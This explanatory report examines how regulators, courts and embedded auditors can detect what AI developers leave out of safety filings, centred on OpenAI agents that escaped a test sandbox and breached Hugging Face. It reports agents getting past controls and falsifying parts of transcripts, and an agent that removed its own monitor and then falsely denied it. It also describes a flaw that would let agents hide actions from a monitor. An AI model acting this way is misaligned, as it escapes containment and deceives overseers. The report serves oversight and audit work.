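The alerts that mattered are easy to pick out after a breach, but on 27 June staff had to decide about one test without knowing what its agents would do two weeks later. Security teams also receive many alerts about harmless activity, and a company that stopped work for each one would finish few tests. An investigator who wrote about the attack on the blog Planned Obsolescence called it "an absolutely wild incident", which is a reason to be cautious about calling it predictable.

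Some failures were recognizable without hindsight. In May, agents that were supposed to be offline had reached the internet, which was a containment failure regardless of what happened next. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

A reviewer could reduce the effect of hindsight by writing notices for the tests that went wrong and for others that did not, using only facts available before each test began. Readers who did not know the outcomes would then say which tests they would have delayed. If they would have delayed nearly all of them, the notice for the July tests would be weaker evidence that OpenAI should have seen the danger.

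A reviewer cannot tell from incidents alone whether vague documents make accidents more likely, because a company may describe its safe operations just as vaguely. The reviewer would need to compare the documents for operations that failed with those for similar operations that succeeded, such as the harmless tests. Developers publish very little about operations that succeeded.

The known failures are not a representative sample either. Hugging Face noticed the attack and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but a smaller organisation might have missed it. Outside researchers found the wiki posts because the edit history was public. Other cases may have left no trace visible outside the developer. California's lawsuit refers to over 80 losses of control, many more than are described here.

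OpenAI looks worse in this comparison partly because it disclosed more. It gave investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts and released dates that count against it. If reviewers criticised only companies that do this, other developers would learn not to disclose incidents. A fairer review would record who found each incident and how, and mark those entries as unknown for companies that disclose less. A developer with no published incidents may have had none, failed to detect them, or decided not to report them.

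## How regulators review filings

Unlike other readers of a safety document, a regulator can order the developer to answer questions. Officials could use that power to uncover an operation that every document leaves out, but they have to decide to use it and know roughly what to ask for. California and the EU both let a developer release a model before any official has approved its safety documents, so officials review those documents only if they choose to.

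### California's two offices

Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites. The Office of Emergency Services receives only the confidential documents, which are reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use.

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports and allows it to review reports from the public. The office must keep developers' summaries of risks from internal model use secure, but the law does not require it to review them. The law also does not expressly empower the office to ask follow-up questions, inspect a company or reject a summary, and it does not set a staffing level for the work.

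Suppose the hypothetical company sends a summary that leaves out its April run with the monitor switched off. The official reviewing it would have no other list of runs to compare it with. If the official became suspicious, they could alert the attorney general or ask the company to volunteer more information.

There appears to be no public record of the office reviewing an internal-use summary. Because the summaries are confidential, the office could have studied every one without outsiders knowing. From January 2027 it must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

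The attorney general has much stronger powers. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer commits a violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. The attorney general can also issue an investigative subpoena, which is an order to hand over records.

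In California, the office that receives the confidential filings cannot compel a company to add to them. A different office can, but it does not automatically receive the filings.

### The EU AI Office

In the EU, the AI Office receives the Model Report and also carries out the Commission's enforcement work. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the Commission to:

- request the documentation that the Act requires, and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer has complied;
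- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code;
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A developer can also be fined just for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. In California, the attorney general may have to go to court over a poor answer to a subpoena.

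The office made its first binding requests for information in August 2026, the month these powers took effect. Each request must state its purpose and a deadline. The usefulness of the answer depends largely on how the request is worded. The invented company could answer a request to describe its monitoring with a general statement. But if the office asked for every training run since March in which a monitor was off, the company would have to list the April run or give a false answer.

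The AI Act protects the confidentiality of companies' replies to the AI Office, so outsiders can't compare them with the Model Reports. The office may find it harder to ask about a model that has never reached the EU market. Its resources are also limited. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, and many of them work on matters other than the safety of frontier models.

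| Document | Who receives it | Power to demand more | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California framework and transparency report | The public | Attorney general's subpoena | $1 million per violation |
| California internal-use summary and incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general's subpoena | $1 million per violation |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | Request for information, then evaluation of the model | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |

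### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, which would have violated both the framework and SB 53.

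OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the model's system card.

Critics rejected both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group.

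An investigator could examine the dispute about wording using published documents. The system card is a weak place to clarify a framework, because OpenAI published it with the release in question. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days. If OpenAI's clarification changed which models needed the safeguards, it belonged in the framework. The law's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements would not settle the matter, because it does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

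The dispute about autonomy is harder to resolve from outside, because an investigator would need the proxy tests, the scores and a record of what the Safety Advisory Group was given. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. As long as the office keeps to that practice, the public will not be able to tell whether it cleared OpenAI after a review or never conducted one.

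The Midas Project could make its accusation only because the framework contained a commitment specific enough to violate. A watchdog would probably find it harder to bring a similar complaint under the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published three months later, because its wording is looser.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published the week the company disclosed it. The breach clearly does not fit three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, but whether it fits the fourth is arguable.

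| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or removes a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | Agents downloaded four private code repositories; no reported injuries | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but with no known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
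| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents; no reported injuries | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, demonstrating materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents got round controls and falsified parts of some transcripts | Arguable |

The fourth definition requires deception. An agent that exploits a software flaw to get past a control does not necessarily deceive anyone. METR's finding that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts is better evidence of deception. OpenAI could reply that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. That would matter only if the definition requires a model to succeed in subverting the monitoring, rather than just to use deception for that purpose.

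KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion probably does not apply to an agent that falsified its own records. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure how well models could hack.

The agents cooperated to break into a real company and quickly gained administrator-level access. A regulator assessing catastrophic risk could reasonably conclude that similar agents might do much worse damage to a hospital or a power company. OpenAI could point out that the agents were mainly trying to understand how a test would score them and attacked no critical infrastructure.

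OpenAI arguably had a duty to report, but the strongest reason for it emerged only when METR published its findings in late August. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack, the 15-day deadline fell on 4 August. If it learned only later that agents had falsified transcripts, it could argue for a later deadline.

The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the spokesperson did not name the authorities.

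The October case in which an Astra agent removed its own monitor, and later wrongly denied doing so, fits the fourth definition better in one respect. The agent was working inside the company, so OpenAI could not easily rely on the exclusion for evaluations. OpenAI could still argue that the false denial did not help subvert the monitor, which was already gone, or that the case did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

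State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but does not think the work is finished. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. According to Gizmodo, it reportedly wants California to require developers to monitor models in training for possible breaches of other organisations' systems. A regulator could check compliance with this requirement, since any training run without a monitor would violate it. The requirement alone would not make developers report a breach that hurt nobody.

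### Demands for records after the breach

Other states have begun questioning OpenAI without relying on SB 53. In early August, 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked it to preserve all materials related to the July intrusion. This request gives investigators no new information, but they can check a safety document only against transcripts that the company has kept.

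According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the attorneys general also asked OpenAI in the letter to suspend only the internal evaluations that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". This request is more useful than a general one to improve safety because it covers a particular class of operation.

Alabama followed with a subpoena containing sixteen requests, six of which repeat the letter almost word for word. The state asked for the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern. Those people could describe warnings that never reached a public document, as happened with the message board before the July breach. But some employees might keep quiet in future if raising a concern could reveal their names to a state investigator.

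A subpoena's wording can also determine whether it goes beyond what the company has already disclosed. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" partly by reference to an OpenAI blog post, but included events "relating to" those in the post. Without those two words, that part of the definition would have covered only the events OpenAI described.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. It covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks as well as the July breach, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information.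 The state sued about seven weeks after the subpoena.

### What California alleges

Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes it as the first by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. The lawsuit makes two claims, and no court has ruled on either, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance because the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

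In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with assurances that it:

- ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight;
- put appropriate safeguards in place throughout the development of its products;
- monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them.

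These are the state's paraphrases. The opening paragraphs of the complaint do not quote or date OpenAI's original statements, and the exact wording could matter in court. For instance, OpenAI's May framework contains nothing as strong as "constant oversight", and it qualifies its statements about sandboxes and monitoring with "by default" and "may".

If the state relies on wording like that, it will have to show that the statements gave a false impression despite their caveats. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if it is literally true. A win for California on that ground would make general statements legally riskier, giving developers a reason to say exactly what they did.

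The state contrasts these assurances with what happened before the breach. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the testing environment, and that it did not follow its own internal policies. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that OpenAI admitted after the breach that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. That admission may help the state's case more than any inference from the attack itself. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

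Other allegations look weaker. The state objects that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models it experiments with, but some tests require this to find out what a model can do. The better criticism is that OpenAI did not replace the safeguards with anything adequate. The state also writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found the link itself, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI was slow to notice in either case, but a court would have to establish which account is right.

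### The figure of over 80 losses of control

The California Attorney General writes in the complaint that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 cases in which its agents escaped its control in tests. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. It is the clearest example so far of an authority learning a fact about a developer's operations that was not in the developer's public documents.

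The figure comes from OpenAI, and IBTimes UK cautions that it does not refer to 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Mint blurs this distinction by describing the breach as one of "at least 80 reported cyber incidents". An agent that left a note on an internal service and one that broke into another company might both count as losses of control. To interpret the figure, a reader would need OpenAI's definition of a loss of control, the date and severity of each case, and the number of tests, since 80 failures in 1,000 tests would be far more alarming than 80 in a million.

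The state wanted details of this kind and alleges that OpenAI refused to provide them for all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, which contained "high-level descriptions of select security incidents". If that is accurate, the attorney general received general statements in response to a legal demand, like those a reader might find in a system card. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* also reports his office's complaint that OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions".

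In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta argues that nobody knows the true extent of OpenAI's violations or the future risk because the company lacks transparency. This is a reasonable argument for making OpenAI produce records, but it does little to show that the unknown incidents were serious, since OpenAI could be silent about 80 minor cases or 80 serious ones.

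### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denies that it stonewalled. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disagrees about severity and points to the June intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal. Both sides could be right about the briefings, because OpenAI could have held them without handing over a list of incidents.

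OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for disclosing misalignment. His objection has some merit, because models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other systems, and OpenAI has disclosed more than most companies. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too. But OpenAI could still have misdescribed its own tests, whatever happened at other companies, and reports published after the breach cannot show that its earlier assurances were accurate.

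### Whether the lawsuit relies on SB 53

The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets it base its claim on a breach of another statute. The allegation that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies could support such a claim, but only a policy that OpenAI had published as part of its SB 53 framework would be binding under SB 53.

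The older laws have some advantages for the state. Under either law, it doesn't have to prove that the breach met one of SB 53's four incident definitions or that anyone died, and it can challenge assurances OpenAI gave anywhere, including in blog posts and interviews.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so one defendant would need 400 violations to owe as much as a single maximum penalty under SB 53. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it instead counted one for each person who received a misleading statement, a million recipients would bring the total to $2.5 billion per defendant.

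The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is seeking an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to change its practices. An injunction could matter more to safety than any penalty. For example, a judge could order OpenAI to have a monitor for every test in which an agent has tools, and later enforce that order. An order to "test safely" would be as hard to enforce as a vague safety document, because OpenAI and the state could disagree about whether a particular test complied.

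Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could also produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" through discovery, the process in which each side has to give the other relevant evidence. The state could ask for the list of over 80 cases and compare it with OpenAI's system cards, incident reports and confidential summaries. Myrow warns that the public may not see the results if the parties settle before trial. A judge can also keep trade secrets and security details under seal.

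Cases like this take a lot of work. The complaint concerns one company, and its first page lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. A state could not investigate every quarterly summary this way, so it would need an easier method of choosing which ones to question.

### The FTC and Australian inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, is investigating the AI industry as a whole. Myrow says the investigation followed the Hugging Face breach, but Axios reported that it had already begun when OpenAI disclosed the breach. The FTC can order companies to hand over documents, and it normally keeps what it collects confidential while an investigation is open. Nothing it has obtained appears to be public yet, and Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

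An industry-wide FTC investigation could compare developers, which California's lawsuit cannot do. The FTC could ask every developer the same question, such as how many times an agent had reached the internet from a closed test since January. The answers could show whether OpenAI's figure of over 80 is high, ordinary or low. The FTC would have to define the event carefully, since companies might otherwise count different things.

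Australia has its own inquiry into the June intrusion. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK. A developer could have left this out of an SB 53 incident report because nobody was hurt. There appears to be no public record of what Australian officials have since obtained from OpenAI. The agents' logs would be especially useful, because officials could learn from them what data the agents copied and whether OpenAI received an alert in June, long before the Australian government learned of the intrusion.

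## How outside auditors look for omissions

A state attorney general with a subpoena still depends on the company to find the right records and hand them over. An auditor who works inside the company can sometimes search the records directly, but will find an operation the documents omit only by starting the search in the right place.

### Checking statements and checking for omissions

In accounting, *vouching* means starting with a statement and looking for the records behind it. To vouch the invented company's claim that a monitor read 92 per cent of the actions in its March training run, an auditor could get the monitor's log and count the actions it read. This would test the claim, but it would not lead the auditor to the company's April run with the monitor off, because no document mentions that run.

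The opposite check is *tracing*, in which the auditor picks a run from the company's records and looks for it in the documents. Financial auditors trace delivery notes to the accounts to find unrecorded sales, and vouch invoices against delivery notes to find sales that never happened.

AI companies have mostly asked outsiders to confirm the companies' own claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI also hoped that these assessments would protect against blind spots, but a company makes no claims about risks it has overlooked, so assessors who only check its claims can miss them.

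Several kinds of record are useful for tracing, and each has a weakness:

| Record | What it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run logs | Which model versions ran, when and for how long | Staff or agents may have changed or deleted entries |
| Permissions | Which agents could use the internet, company code or login details | Actual access may differ from the settings |
| Compute bills | That a run took place, even if it has no log | Small tests barely affect the total |
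| Monitoring records | Runs or periods with no monitor | They may not list runs that were never connected to the monitor |

The auditor can also compare these records with one another. If the company paid for 1 million chip-hours in April but its logged runs used only 940,000, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 60,000. The machines may have been idle, or the company may have used them for a training run it didn't log.

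Outsiders can't do any of this unless the developer gives them access, and the developer's list may be incomplete. An auditor who relied on OpenAI's account of which models it had shut down after the Hugging Face breach would have missed the version that staff found six days later. Agents can also tamper with records, as METR found in some of the transcripts from that breach, so auditors need copies that agents can't edit.

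Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants the same access as an employee for this reason. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo thinks evaluators need all the relevant data, logs and documentation, even if the developer would rather hide something unfavourable. The article also cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, who argues that when a model is tested for resistance to being shut down, outsiders need this material to tell whether the developer trained it to do well on the test. If it did, an auditor who checked only the published score would find it accurate but not learn that the model had been trained for the test.

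### How many runs to check

A large developer carries out too many runs for an auditor to trace them all, so the auditor has to take a sample. Let *p* be the share of runs that no document describes. The chance that a randomly chosen run is documented is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of *n* chosen runs are documented is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the auditor to be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one omission, that second chance must be no more than 0.05. This gives:

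*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The table applies the formula to a large pool of runs.

| Share of runs undocumented | Sample needed | Chance that 299 runs include an omission |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |

An auditor who checks 299 randomly chosen runs and finds all of them in the documents can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all runs are missing. This is the 3/*n* rule from the worked safety case, applied to omissions instead of accidents.

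The checking need not take long, because an auditor tracing a run mainly needs its version, dates, permissions and safeguards, not a full transcript. If each run took half an hour, a team of six could trace 299 runs in about three working days.

Random sampling is much less useful for finding rare omissions. If three runs out of 10,000 are undocumented, a sample of 299 has only about a 9 per cent chance of including any of them. The auditor would have to check about 6,300 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Those three runs could be the most dangerous the company held, even though its documentation may sound thorough. All four of Anthropic's cyber incidents, for example, came from just seven runs.

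The auditor should therefore sample the risky runs separately. Suppose permission and safeguard records show that 200 of the 10,000 runs had internet access or had safeguards turned off, and the three undocumented runs are among those 200. A random sample of 100 from that group would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. The auditor could instead check all 200 and be certain of finding all three, then check a random sample of 299 from the other 9,800 runs. This would take 499 checks instead of 6,300.

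This works only if the auditor can identify the risky runs. Anthropic's seven runs would have looked low-risk to an auditor who sorted them by their written instructions, which told the models they had no internet access. Network logs would have been a better guide, so sorting runs by what the systems did is safer than sorting them by what staff intended.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every omission in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 80 per cent of them, the sample needed for a 1 per cent omission rate rises from 299 to 373. The assumption matters more when the auditor is looking for an unreported event within a run, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, because someone has to read the transcript to find it.

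Transcripts are so long and numerous that auditors increasingly have AI agents read them. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that these agents make mistakes and need to be evaluated too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, wrote afterwards that his team's analysis agents often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident. An auditor can measure how much the agents miss by planting known events in some transcripts and counting how many they find.

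### Levels of access and assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thoroughly the auditor could investigate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They recommend AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company.

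At AAL-4, the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. So today, an auditor who searches for omissions and finds none still can't promise that the company hid nothing.

They want auditors to have more access when the level of assurance is higher, including access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Some of this access would support tracing. For example, an auditor could search the computing records for runs that no one had mentioned. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

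Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a company's overall risk from one part of it, such as a single model. An auditor could test a released model thoroughly and learn nothing about an internal one. They want audits to cover internal deployment and each audit's conclusions to lapse when its assumptions stop being true. Otherwise, an auditor who traced every run in April would seem to vouch for the runs in June as well.

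Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all now assess OpenAI, helped write the paper. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations would also benefit if more companies had to commission audits. The proposals would be more credible if regulators and developers tested them too.

METR published its own proposal for access in October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication of assessments, and openness about limits on access and redactions. Mother Jones adds that METR thinks outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

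### Outside reviews of risk reports

Anthropic has had outsiders review its risk reports since 2025. In one of the earliest reviews, METR assessed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning.

METR has since criticised Anthropic for relying on the survey of 16 staff in its section on automated research. Anthropic also redacted much of what METR later published about the pace of AI development at the company.

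SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and then began reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

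A specialist can often spot a missing risk or a badly designed test in a chapter like this. But a reviewer who starts with the company's report mostly confirms what it says. Someone could have confirmed that every sentence in Anthropic's February risk report was accurate without learning about the unfiltered contractor platforms. A list of every system that gave people access to Claude would have been more useful for finding those platforms.

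METR and Redwood Research came closer to this approach when they examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. An auditor who read only the monitor's reports would have had no reason to look for those actions.

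OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, but the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published the summary.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

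On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge to bring in outside evaluators and give them employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators are *embedded assessors*, who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff.

The assessors can use some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from partway through training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation has a different task:

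| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their training or safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models and periods; staff authorised by OpenAI |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | One run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
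| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR's assessment has the clearest scope for sampling. Within one run, METR can choose its own priorities and sample the model's training attempts, test attempts and monitoring records, so it could find misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. But it cannot find omissions in any other run, however many records it samples from this one. As thezvi points out, OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

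Apollo's work covers more kinds of operation. A team of six will spend four months on four questions, set out in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026):

- whether training rewards subversion;
- whether tests can draw it out;
- whether it happens during internal deployment;
- whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The question about internal deployment is the most relevant to omissions, because outsiders know little about how staff use the models. OpenAI has agreed to provide relevant code, datasets and training records, and to let Apollo question intermediate versions of models. It can still withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has promised not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

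That promise is valuable, but Apollo may have trouble telling whether OpenAI has kept it, because the record of a failed safeguard is often both embarrassing and sensitive. Apollo could test the promise by recording each refusal and its stated reason, then comparing refusals for favourable and unfavourable material. It could do this only for records it knew existed.

### What staff may tell the assessors

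OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

This could exclude the people who know most about an omission, even if OpenAI chooses in good faith. For example, one team noticed agents passing messages in May, but the leaders who did not know about the agents' message board in early July might well have left that team off a list of useful people to interview.

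Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless Apollo confirms it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

If an engineer at the invented company told an assessor about the unmonitored April run, terms like Apollo's would let the assessor publish that fact after finding the run in the logs. Without the logs or an attestation, the assessor could report only that the company had declined to confirm something. Readers would know that information was missing, but not that it concerned an unmonitored training run.

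Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on what training rewards and another on tests, internal deployment and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer exercise, when METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions.

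### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Critics argue that these terms give assessors far less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Without Slack, assessors have to know what to ask for, so they could miss an undocumented test that an employee might learn about from a colleague's passing remark.

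Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can approve individual members of some research teams, and that each assessor has different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these objections rest largely on the published terms. Different terms are reasonable for different tasks, but letting a company reject individual assessors is harder to defend, unless it must give a reason that the assessor can publish.

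Another criticism is that none of the four projects is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. thezvi regards such checks as the main job of an embedded evaluator. An assessor might discover a breach of OpenAI's policy while studying a model, but would be more likely to do so with a list of the company's commitments and permission to test each one.

The strongest criticism came from people who had worked with outside investigators. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, and was later one of three safety researchers the company dismissed. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was now quietly abandoning. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access while he was at the company. Whatever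 the reasons for the dismissals, they could also make other employees less willing to talk to assessors.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, says that the assessors have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for testing important safety claims. The company adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally.

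This is a fair defence of a pilot. The four organisations are credible, and their work could uncover failures that no public document mentions. But Altman's promise was about the level of access, and Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier despite the lack of common standards. The agreements look like a useful first phase that does not yet meet the promise.

Researchers from Nightingale warn in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that the limits may also keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding on whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. If so, the most useful thing Apollo could give other auditors might be a list of the records it needed and did not get.

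### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. Six people have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

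Two of these exceptions could hide operations from the auditors. Without customer data, METR may be unable to trace what partners do with models that have reduced safeguards. If Anthropic's lawyers investigated an incident, some of their findings might be privileged. Architecture matters less for listing operations, and Anthropic generally tries to share it when an assessment really needs it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

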